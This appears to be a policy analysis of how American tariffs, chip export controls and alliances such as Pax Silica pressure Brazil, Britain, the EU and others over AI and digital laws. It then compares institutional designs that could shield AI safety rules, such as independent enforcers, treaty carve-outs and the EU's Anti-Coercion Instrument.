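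In July 2024 Britain's new government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful AI models, but ministers did not introduce a bill. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Days later the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work.

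These decisions could reflect a wish to please Washington, or a wish for AI investment and economic growth, as ministers said. Britain treated online safety and AI differently, which suggests that publicity matters. The Online Safety Act was already law, and parents' groups and a regulator were defending it. The AI bill had no published text, so nobody could point to a clause that had been removed.

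### Brazil and the finished Section 301 case

Brazil shows what happens when a government refuses. USTR opened a Section 301 case against it in July 2025 at Trump's direction. In its Federal Register notice, USTR accused Brazilian courts of issuing secret orders that made American platforms remove posts and suspend political critics. The case also covered ethanol, preferential tariffs, corruption, patents and illegal deforestation.

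In its June 2026 determination, USTR (2026) found against Brazil in all six areas. The digital findings concern the court orders and the penalties for disobeying them, which included blocking X in Brazil from August to October 2024. They also concern the government's support for Pix, an instant payment system that the central bank both runs and regulates. Financial institutions with more than 500,000 accounts must offer Pix and display it at least as prominently as competing services, according to Crowell & Moring's *USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices in Six Issue Areas Actionable* (2026).

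USTR made no finding about AI. It also declined, "at this time", to rule on Brazil's limits on sending personal data abroad or on a 2025 decision by Brazil's Supreme Court that made platforms liable for more of what users post, but it could return to both.

Brazil replied in its *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026) that the laws apply equally to domestic and foreign companies. It noted that Google Pay had been the largest company starting payments through Pix, and that the US Federal Reserve also runs an instant payment system. More broadly, Brazil objected that USTR had set no limit on which policies could count as unfair. If USTR can call a confidential court order with fines attached unreasonable, it could say the same of a confidential order to withdraw a dangerous AI model.

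On July 15, after a hearing with 77 witnesses, USTR (2026) announced a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods, which took effect a week later. Xinhua's *U.S. unveils 25 pct tariffs on certain goods from Brazil* (2026) lists coffee, beef and some orange products among the exemptions. These spared American shoppers and some of Brazil's most important exporters, which reduced the pressure on Lula. The new rate was also half the 50% that Brazil had already withstood on many goods until the U.S. Supreme Court struck that tariff down in February.

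American companies did try to bring AI into the dispute. In comments on the proposed tariff, CCIA (2026) listed "burdensome AI regulation" among nine further barriers. It acknowledged that the determination had not addressed them and asked USTR to keep pursuing them.

Brazil's AI bill would sort systems by risk and regulate the use of copyrighted work. The Senate passed it in December 2024, and the lower house has not voted on it. In June 2026 the speaker, Hugo Motta, said the bill's rapporteur was still writing his report and the two chambers had to agree, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). By July Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On October 1 the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other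 proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

A tariff could have contributed to this, but the bill had been waiting for seven months when USTR opened its case. Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, blames a group of Brazilian legislators allied with the platforms. He says their strategy is to delay the vote as long as possible, then strip the text of substance and leave the difficult subjects to later regulation. He adds that the group has allies in Washington, so domestic lobbying and foreign pressure are not fully separate.

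Washington attacked a second Brazilian bill far more directly. Lula's government proposed new competition rules for large digital platforms in September 2025, two months after the Section 301 case began. The rules would apply to companies with revenue above 50 billion reais worldwide (roughly $9 billion) or 5 billion reais in Brazil. The competition authority would also have to justify each designation, according to Oliveira and Feitosa (2026), in *Sem consenso, votação do PL das big techs é adiada na Câmara*. This requirement answers part of the American complaint about the Digital Markets Act.

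It did not satisfy American critics. In July 2026 Smith, Jordan and Bean (2026) and other House members urged the administration to raise the bill in any trade talks with Brazil. Motta postponed the vote twice in November. *Câmara adia novamente votação do projeto de lei de mercados digitais* (Altoé, 2026) reported that before the second postponement the rapporteur had revised the text to win over parties and businesses. In early December the lower house passed the bill and sent it to the Senate, according to *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* (Vilanova, 2026).

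The platform bill advanced even though American politicians had singled it out, while the AI bill, which they mostly ignored, did not. The opposite would be more likely if the tariff were the main obstacle to Brazilian technology laws. The government's strong support for the platform bill seems to have mattered more. Nor were Brazil's legislators avoiding AI altogether. Three weeks after USTR's finding, a lower-house committee approved a separate bill on the rights of AI users, including audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

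### Chips, models and alliances

Small economies may depend on the United States more for AI than for export sales. Almost every country that wants a large data center needs chips designed by American companies, and many businesses rely on American models.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. It exempted 18 close allies, among them Britain and South Korea. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply. The rule was meant to keep chips from China, but a similar system could also be used to press countries to change their AI laws.

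Chip controls would be a less visible form of pressure than tariffs. USTR has to publish a notice and hold hearings before it imposes a Section 301 tariff, but an official could punish a country by leaving its export license applications unanswered. Suppose a Malaysian company has ordered 100,000 chips at $30,000 each and expects them to stay useful for five years. A six-month delay would waste about a tenth of their useful life, worth $300 million, and the company might never learn the reason.

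Allies cannot count on better treatment. When the US government barred non-Americans from Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, it made no exception for British or Korean users. Nobody has reported a demand to change a foreign law in return for access, but governments now know that Washington can cut off models as well as chips.

Alliance membership is a gentler form of leverage. Pax Silica is an American-led group that coordinates AI supply chains, from minerals to chips. Britain, South Korea, Japan and India are members, and the EU joined in June 2026. Argentina, Chile and three other countries were due to join the same week, bringing the total to 24, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that relays Financial Times and Euronews reports. The European Commission stressed that the group's declaration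 is not legally binding. France was among the most vocal critics, calling the project an attempt to "colonize Europe".

In November the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a broader economic security pact. EU governments objected to the pact's vague definitions and its language on superintelligence, and feared it would limit their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The United States and nine other participants signed the resulting San Francisco Declaration, according to *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. These ten signatories were fewer than half of the 24 members expected in June.

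The European objections are about what members might have to accept later, not about a safety rule that anyone has already given up. A large bloc can hesitate over such a pact, but a country that hopes to host its first big data center has more reason to sign, and then to avoid passing a law that its new partners dislike.

### Concessions on record and rules that never appeared

Most documented concessions in these five countries concern taxes, platforms and data. There is less evidence about AI safety rules, and it is more ambiguous.

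| Country | Documented digital concession | AI safety rule possibly affected | Other explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | Promise on digital rules; platform bill put off | Light enforcement of the AI Basic Act | Korean companies were not ready |
| Malaysia | Limits on digital taxes, fees and source-code demands; duty to consult | None known | – |
| Indonesia | Limits on digital taxes | None known | – |
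| Britain | None on online safety | AI safety bill never introduced | Priority given to growth and investment |
| Brazil | None | AI bill stalled in the lower house | Domestic lobbying; disagreement between the chambers |

To show that trade pressure stopped a rule from being proposed, one first needs evidence that officials had planned it, such as a dated draft, a budget for a new regulator or a place on the legislative calendar. There is such evidence for Britain's AI bill because ministers announced it. Malaysia and Indonesia have no known comparable plan for testing frontier models.

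The next step is to look for a change that followed a specific demand. An internal memo in which a trade ministry asks colleagues to hold back a bill would be strong evidence, as the European Commission's 2021 note on source code was. Public remarks can also help if they go against the speaker's interest. A Korean official who admits that trade talks are blocking a popular bill has little reason to invent it. Greer's remark to Congress in April 2026 that France had not raised its digital tax and that "we've helped prevent that" is weaker evidence, because he had an obvious reason to take credit.

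Another way to tell whether tariffs alone were holding back a law is to see whether ministers revive it once the tariffs go. The Supreme Court's ruling of February 2026 might have provided such a test, but Trump immediately imposed a replacement tariff and USTR opened new cases within weeks, so no government had time to conclude that the threat was over.

Korea shelved the platform bill, which Washington had named, but let the AI law, which Washington had not named, take effect. This suggests that American pressure there worked against specific laws and did not make the government afraid of technology laws in general. If so, a sharp rise in American complaints about AI testing duties would be an early warning for countries as dependent as Korea and Malaysia.

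## Which institutional designs protect safety rules?

The evidence is strongest for taking enforcement away from trade negotiators. Treaty wording that reserves the right to regulate comes second, because it has some record of protecting rules against treaty claims, though none against tariffs. Shared standards and matching laws come third, the European Parliament's conditions on the Turnberry deal fourth, and the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument last. No government has yet used any of these to defend an AI safety rule against a tariff threat, so this ranking relies on experience with other rules.

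Under the condition given earlier, a government concedes when the expected loss from a tariff (p × L) exceeds the value of the rule (B) plus the harm from inviting further demands (R).

| Design | What it changes in the condition | Best evidence so far | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate enforcer | Removes L from the enforcer's decision | Brazil's courts ignored a 50% tariff | Voters have less control |
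| Treaty carve-out | Lowers p for treaty claims | Exceptions for tobacco and banking rules | Can shelter protectionism |
| Shared standards and matching laws | Lowers p | Mostly indirect | Slow to correct |
| Conditions on a trade deal | Lowers p | In force since mid-2026, with little visible effect | Reopens the deal when it expires |
| Anti-Coercion Instrument | Lowers p | One ambiguous episode | Escalation |

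### An enforcer outside the trade talks

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, whose commissioners adopt fines together. One of them is responsible for trade negotiations, which is how the trade commissioner could hold up the fine on Google's advertising business in September 2025. The same month, Godement suggested that penalties under the EU's platform laws could serve as bargaining chips. They could do so only because the Commission both imposes the penalties and negotiates the tariffs.

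If a separate agency set the fines, the Commission could not offer Washington a smaller one. The agency's director would still have to judge how serious a breach was, but a threatened tariff on cars would be irrelevant to that judgment. Washington might then see less point in making the threat, which would lower p as well.

The European Parliament wanted a more independent AI Office. Its June 2023 version of the AI Act would have made the office a separate EU body with its own legal personality, though with mostly advisory and coordinating tasks. The final law gave the office much stronger powers but left it inside the Commission. German politicians have made a similar proposal in competition policy, calling for an independent European cartel office since the 1990s, without success.

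The EU already has agencies that can fine companies. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which supervises credit rating agencies, fined Moody's €3.7 million in 2021. But the Court of Justice limits how much discretion EU lawmakers can give these agencies, and deciding whether a developer has reduced a risk far enough requires a lot of discretion. Setting up an agency is also slow. The Commission proposed an anti-money-laundering authority in 2021, and it will not start supervising financial companies directly until 2028.

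Brazil provides the toughest test of independence. Its Supreme Court convicted Jair Bolsonaro in September 2025, a month after the 50% tariff that Trump imposed over the prosecution took effect. The tariff did not stop the case, but Brazil still faced the tariff. An independent enforcer may therefore protect a rule but leave the country's exporters exposed to tariffs.

Ofcom opened its investigation of X while Britain's technology deal was on hold, but this is weaker evidence because British ministers were angry about Grok's sexual images too and did not want to stop the case. Independence also does not guarantee vigorous enforcement. Ireland's data protection regulator was independent when it refused to investigate Max Schrems's complaint about Facebook in 2013.

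The main objection to leaving enforcement to an independent agency is that it weakens democratic control. A car worker who loses a job to tariffs imposed in retaliation for a fine on an AI developer can vote against a minister, but not against the head of an agency. Elected politicians are also supposed to weigh jobs against safety, and a regulator that looks only at safety could cause job losses that most voters would reject. Parliament could answer part of this objection by setting the agency's duties in law, questioning its director in public and letting courts review its decisions.

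A smaller reform would leave the AI Office inside the Commission but set deadlines for its cases. If the Commission missed a deadline, it would have to publish its reasons, including any objection from a commissioner responsible for another policy area. Commissioners could still delay a case for the sake of a trade deal, but outsiders could challenge the missed deadline and the published reasons.

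### Reserving AI safety in a treaty

A carve-out places a type of law outside some or all of a treaty's obligations. The EU's model clauses on data protection are an example. A carve-out can spare a government from having to prove that its rule is necessary, as the general exceptions require. For AI safety, one might read:

> 1. Nothing in this Agreement prevents a Party from requiring developers to test AI systems, secure them, report incidents or submit to inspection, in order to prevent loss of life or other serious harm to the public.
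> 2. A Party may require access to source code, algorithms and model weights for these purposes if it keeps them confidential.
> 3. Each Party decides what level of protection is appropriate.
> 4. A Party shall not use this Article to favor its own developers.
> 5. No Party shall make a tariff concession depend on another Party weakening, delaying or not enforcing these requirements.

Suppose a government relies on this clause to inspect the weights of every model above a certain size, and all the affected developers are foreign. A challenger would first cite paragraph 4 and argue that the threshold spares domestic companies. It could add that paragraph 3 lets the government choose its level of protection but not its method, so a panel may still ask whether testing through an API would have been enough. The challenger would probably also dispute whether the harm is "serious", especially if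 the law covers hiring software as well as biological weapons.

Paragraph 5 would be the hardest to enforce. A government could bring up steel tariffs and AI testing in the same week and deny any connection. To prove one, the other side would need evidence like Lutnick's open offer on steel, and negotiators would learn to be more discreet after one dispute.

Deleting paragraph 4 would strengthen the carve-out, but few trading partners would accept it, because a government could call almost any protectionist rule a safety measure. Naming AI safety could also backfire, because a panel might infer that the parties had deliberately left out other AI rules, such as those against discrimination.

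The WTO's rules on financial services contain a similar carve-out for "prudential reasons", such as protecting depositors. Argentina relied on it to defend restrictions on companies from countries that did not share tax information. In 2015 a WTO panel rejected that defense because the measures had no rational connection to a prudential aim. So a carve-out can leave a government considerable freedom without covering every measure the government labels as safety.

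The CPTPP, the Pacific trade agreement, lets governments stop foreign investors from using its arbitration system against tobacco controls. Negotiators added this exception after Philip Morris used another treaty to challenge Australia's plain cigarette packs. No tobacco claim is known to have been brought under the agreement, but Philip Morris's losses against Australia and Uruguay also gave other companies a reason not to try. The exception does not stop other governments from bringing complaints against tobacco controls.

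None of this would prevent a Section 301 case, which does not require a treaty breach. President Clinton's 2000 order on HIV/AIDS medicines did more to prevent such cases because it restricted USTR itself. Congress could pass a similar exemption for AI safety laws that treat foreign and domestic developers alike. The president would have to sign it, or Congress would have to override a veto, and the president could still impose national-security tariffs under Section 232.

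A carve-out can also make a mistake in a treaty hard to correct. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites researchers who think governments should revise computing thresholds as often as every couple of months. Treaties rarely change that fast, so it is safer for the treaty to name the harm and leave the threshold to domestic law.

### Common standards and matching laws

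A government can also defend a rule by basing it on a relevant international standard. Under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers, judges presume that such a rule does not restrict trade unnecessarily if it pursues a legitimate aim. The presumption does not excuse discrimination, and the agreement covers goods, not services.

Who writes the standard also matters. In a 2012 dispute about "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body held that an international standard-setting body must be open to every WTO member. The group behind the standard in that case admitted new members only by invitation. A test agreed by a few friendly governments might therefore not count as an international standard, while one from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) probably would. ISO has published a standard for managing AI within a company, but following it does not show whether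 a model could help someone build a weapon.

A weak international standard can be used to challenge a stricter law. Governments may depart from an international standard only if it would be ineffective or inappropriate for their aims. The EU lost a case in 2002 because it let only one species of fish be sold as sardines, while the international standard allowed others. If industry wrote a lenient international standard for AI testing, a government that wanted stricter testing would have to explain why the standard was not good enough.

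National AI institutes could supply better tests. Nine countries and the EU founded a network of these institutes in November 2024, and members have tested the same models together to find out why their results differ. Scholefield and colleagues propose going much further, with a treaty that would let such a network audit powerful models and pause their development if the risks were unacceptable.

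Agreement on the details is a long way off. Treaty proposals have set thresholds as low as 10^21 training operations and as high as 10^25, a 10,000-fold range. Britain's institute reportedly did not think its evaluations could certify a system as safe. A standard can still specify which tests a developer must run and how to report the results, without treating a pass as proof of safety.

The American institute may be an awkward partner. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Partly for this reason, joint tests would be useful evidence in a trade dispute. Washington would find it hard to dismiss a method its own experts had helped design.

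Matching laws can protect a rule without any treaty. The developer in the earlier example spends €60 million a year on the EU's safety duties. If California's law also required 80% of that work, repealing the EU duties would save the company only €12 million a year. It would have less reason to ask for a tariff threat, and USTR would find it harder to call the EU duties unreasonable.

The evidence for this is modest. No Section 301 case has yet targeted an AI safety rule, but most of these rules are too new for that to mean much. CCIA called South Korea's computing threshold discriminatory even though California's is the same, so a matching law evidently does not stop a trade association from complaining, though USTR may respond differently.

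The US state laws that resemble foreign rules are also insecure. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If Congress replaced the state laws with similar federal duties, foreign rules would be easier to defend. If it blocked state regulation without replacing it, foreign rules would lose much of the protection that comes from resembling US law.

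When governments copy each other's laws, they also copy any errors in them. If six countries adopted a threshold that missed the most dangerous models, any country that corrected it alone would lose some of the protection that comes from having matching laws. The countries could reduce this problem by agreeing on the kind of test and the information companies must report, while each kept the power to change its own threshold.

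### The Parliament's conditions on the Turnberry deal

The European Parliament approved the EU's tariff cuts under the Turnberry deal on June 16, 2026, by 440 votes to 151 with 50 abstentions (European Parliament's *Adjustment of customs duties and opening of tariff quotas* (2026)). Bernd Lange, Parliament's lead negotiator, called the deal "unbalanced and unfair" but said members had secured a safety net against future American tariffs (Brussels Signal's *European Parliament approves EU-US tariff deal branded unbalanced and unfair* (2026)).

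In March, Parliament had asked for a stronger version that would have let the EU suspend its concessions if Trump made new threats, according to The Parliament Magazine's *The European Parliament backs unpopular U.S. trade deal*. According to Pinsent Masons, threats to European territory, like the one he had made over Greenland, would have counted.

| | Parliament's position, March 2026 | Final regulation, June 2026 |
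| --- | --- | --- |
| Expiry date | March 31, 2028 | December 31, 2029 |
| Start of the EU's tariff cuts | After the US had kept its side of the deal | At once |
| Threats | Could lead to suspension, including threats to territory | Count if they sufficiently indicate a future breach or disruption of trade |
| High US tariffs on products made with steel or aluminum | EU cuts would wait until the US lowered them | Commission may restore some EU tariffs if the US rate is still above 15% at the end of 2026 |

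Parliament voted after Trump had threatened "much higher" tariffs unless the EU acted by July 4, according to South China Morning Post's *EU bows to Trump pressure on tariffs but warns of future chaos* (2026), a Reuters report. The threat may have encouraged members to accept weaker conditions, but they also had to compromise with the 27 governments, as they do on any EU law.

The conditions mainly protect tariff terms. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on the adjustment of customs duties on imports of certain goods* (2026) allows the Commission to suspend the cuts if the United States breaks the deal, restricts European companies' access to its market, discriminates against them or otherwise disrupts trade. The list does not mention digital laws. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, notes that companies must comply with EU law to sell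 in the EU. Courts can use the recital to interpret the regulation, but it does not stop the EU from weakening a law.

The protection for AI rules is therefore indirect. If Trump raised the car tariff to 25% because the Commission had fined an AI developer, he would break the 15% ceiling and the Commission could suspend the cuts. It could also suspend them if he made a sufficiently credible threat to raise the tariff. But if Washington offered to lower its 50% steel tariff in return for less AI testing, the offer would not break the deal, because the deal did not include a lower steel tariff. The regulation also would not stop the Commission from quietly dropping an AI case to avoid a dispute.

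Suspension is also a weak threat. The Commission estimates that the EU collected only about €3 billion in tariffs on American goods in 2023, so restoring the old rates would not cost American exporters much. The Commission may also choose not to suspend the cuts even if all the conditions are met, and Parliament can send it evidence but cannot force it to act.

The conditions did not deter Trump from making threats over digital taxes and technology fines in the month after the regulation's adoption, although they may have made him less willing to carry out those threats. On July 31 the Commission indefinitely extended the suspension of its planned retaliation against American goods (European Commission's *EU extends suspension of EU rebalancing measures against the United States* (2026)).

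The expiry date may be more useful. If nobody renews the regulation, the tariff cuts end in 2029 without anyone having to accuse the United States of a breach. Members of Parliament could refuse to renew them unless the United States stops threatening tariffs over EU technology laws. American negotiators could use the same deadline to ask for changes to the AI Act.

### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

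The EU designed a separate law for threats of this kind after China restricted trade with Lithuania in 2021 over its ties with Taiwan. The Anti-Coercion Instrument, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), covers any country that restricts trade or investment, or threatens to, in order to make the EU or a member government adopt, change or drop an act. An act can be a law, a decision or even the expression of a position, so a tariff threat meant to stop the Commission from opening an AI investigation or proposing a new safety law could qualify.

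| Step | Who decides | Time allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examine the measure or threat | Commission | Normally up to 4 months |
| Find that it is coercion | Member governments, by qualified majority | Normally 8 to 10 weeks |
| Hold talks and assess whether to respond | Commission | Normally up to 6 months |
| Adopt countermeasures | Commission, after a vote by national officials | No fixed limit |
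| Put them into effect | Commission | Normally within 3 months |

If every step took its full time, the process would last more than 15 months, while Trump gave Canada about a week. The Commission can move faster. If the coercion is only a threat, the Commission can prepare countermeasures that start on the same day as the tariff. These can include tariffs, limits on American services, exclusion from public contracts and restrictions on intellectual property, but they may not exceed the harm done to the EU.

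When deciding whether something is coercion, the EU must consider whether the other country has a legitimate, internationally recognized concern and whether it first tried in good faith to settle the matter. The United States could argue that it was only objecting to discrimination. Lutnick's steel offer is also hard to classify as coercion, because Washington did not originally impose the steel tariff to change digital laws. Schild nonetheless argues in *US Coercion and EU Responses* that the EU could have used its Anti-Coercion Instrument in response to the offer.

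The EU has never used its Anti-Coercion Instrument. It came close after Trump's tariffs of April 2025, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Anti Coercion Instrument*, but then settled at Turnberry. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with an extra 10% tariff over Greenland, officials again discussed using the instrument, and he withdrew the threat. His withdrawal is the best evidence that the instrument deters anyone, but stock markets had also fallen sharply and may have influenced him more.

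The voting rule is one obstacle, because a finding of coercion needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four governments can block it if they represent more than 35% of the population, and Germany and Italy alone represent almost a third. The Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, published in November 2026, examined 27 cases of pressure on member states since 2016. In every case, at most seven countries were directly targeted or especially exposed, so they needed the votes of governments with less at stake.

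That finding fits pressure on a single country, such as a tariff on French wine over France's digital tax, better than a tariff on the whole EU. All 27 governments would have something to lose in a dispute over the AI Act, but they would probably still disagree about whether retaliation was worth the risk, as they did in July 2025. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, conclude that a lack of political will is a greater constraint than a lack of legal powers.

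The Observatory proposes letting the Commission make the finding of coercion, while governments keep more control over how the EU retaliates. This would remove an early veto, because a government afraid of retaliation can now block even a formal statement that coercion has occurred. The Observatory also wants published indicators that would oblige the Commission to examine a case. That duty might matter more than the new power, because the Commission has also been reluctant to confront Washington.

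Compensation could make it easier for a government to hold out. In cep's *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance* (2026), André Wolf recommends compensating the companies and member states that suffer most from a dispute. In one of the earlier invented cases, a government conceded because it treated a €10 billion loss as €15 billion when the loss fell on carmakers. If compensation brought the figure back to €10 billion, p × L would fall from €7.5 billion to €5 billion, below the €7 billion needed for a concession. Taxpayers would bear part of the carmakers' loss. The Commission was due to present a plan in December 2026 for sharing such costs.

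Retaliation could also escalate. Steptoe suggests that the EU could withhold chipmaking machines made by the Dutch company ASML, but expects Europe's dependence on American cloud computing and AI to limit how far the EU would go. Washington could respond by cutting off chips or advanced models, which might hurt European companies more than the original tariff. Wolf advises the EU to be honest about the limits of its countermeasures and to avoid a war of words. That is sensible, but admitting those limits publicly would also show Washington how much pressure the EU can withstand.
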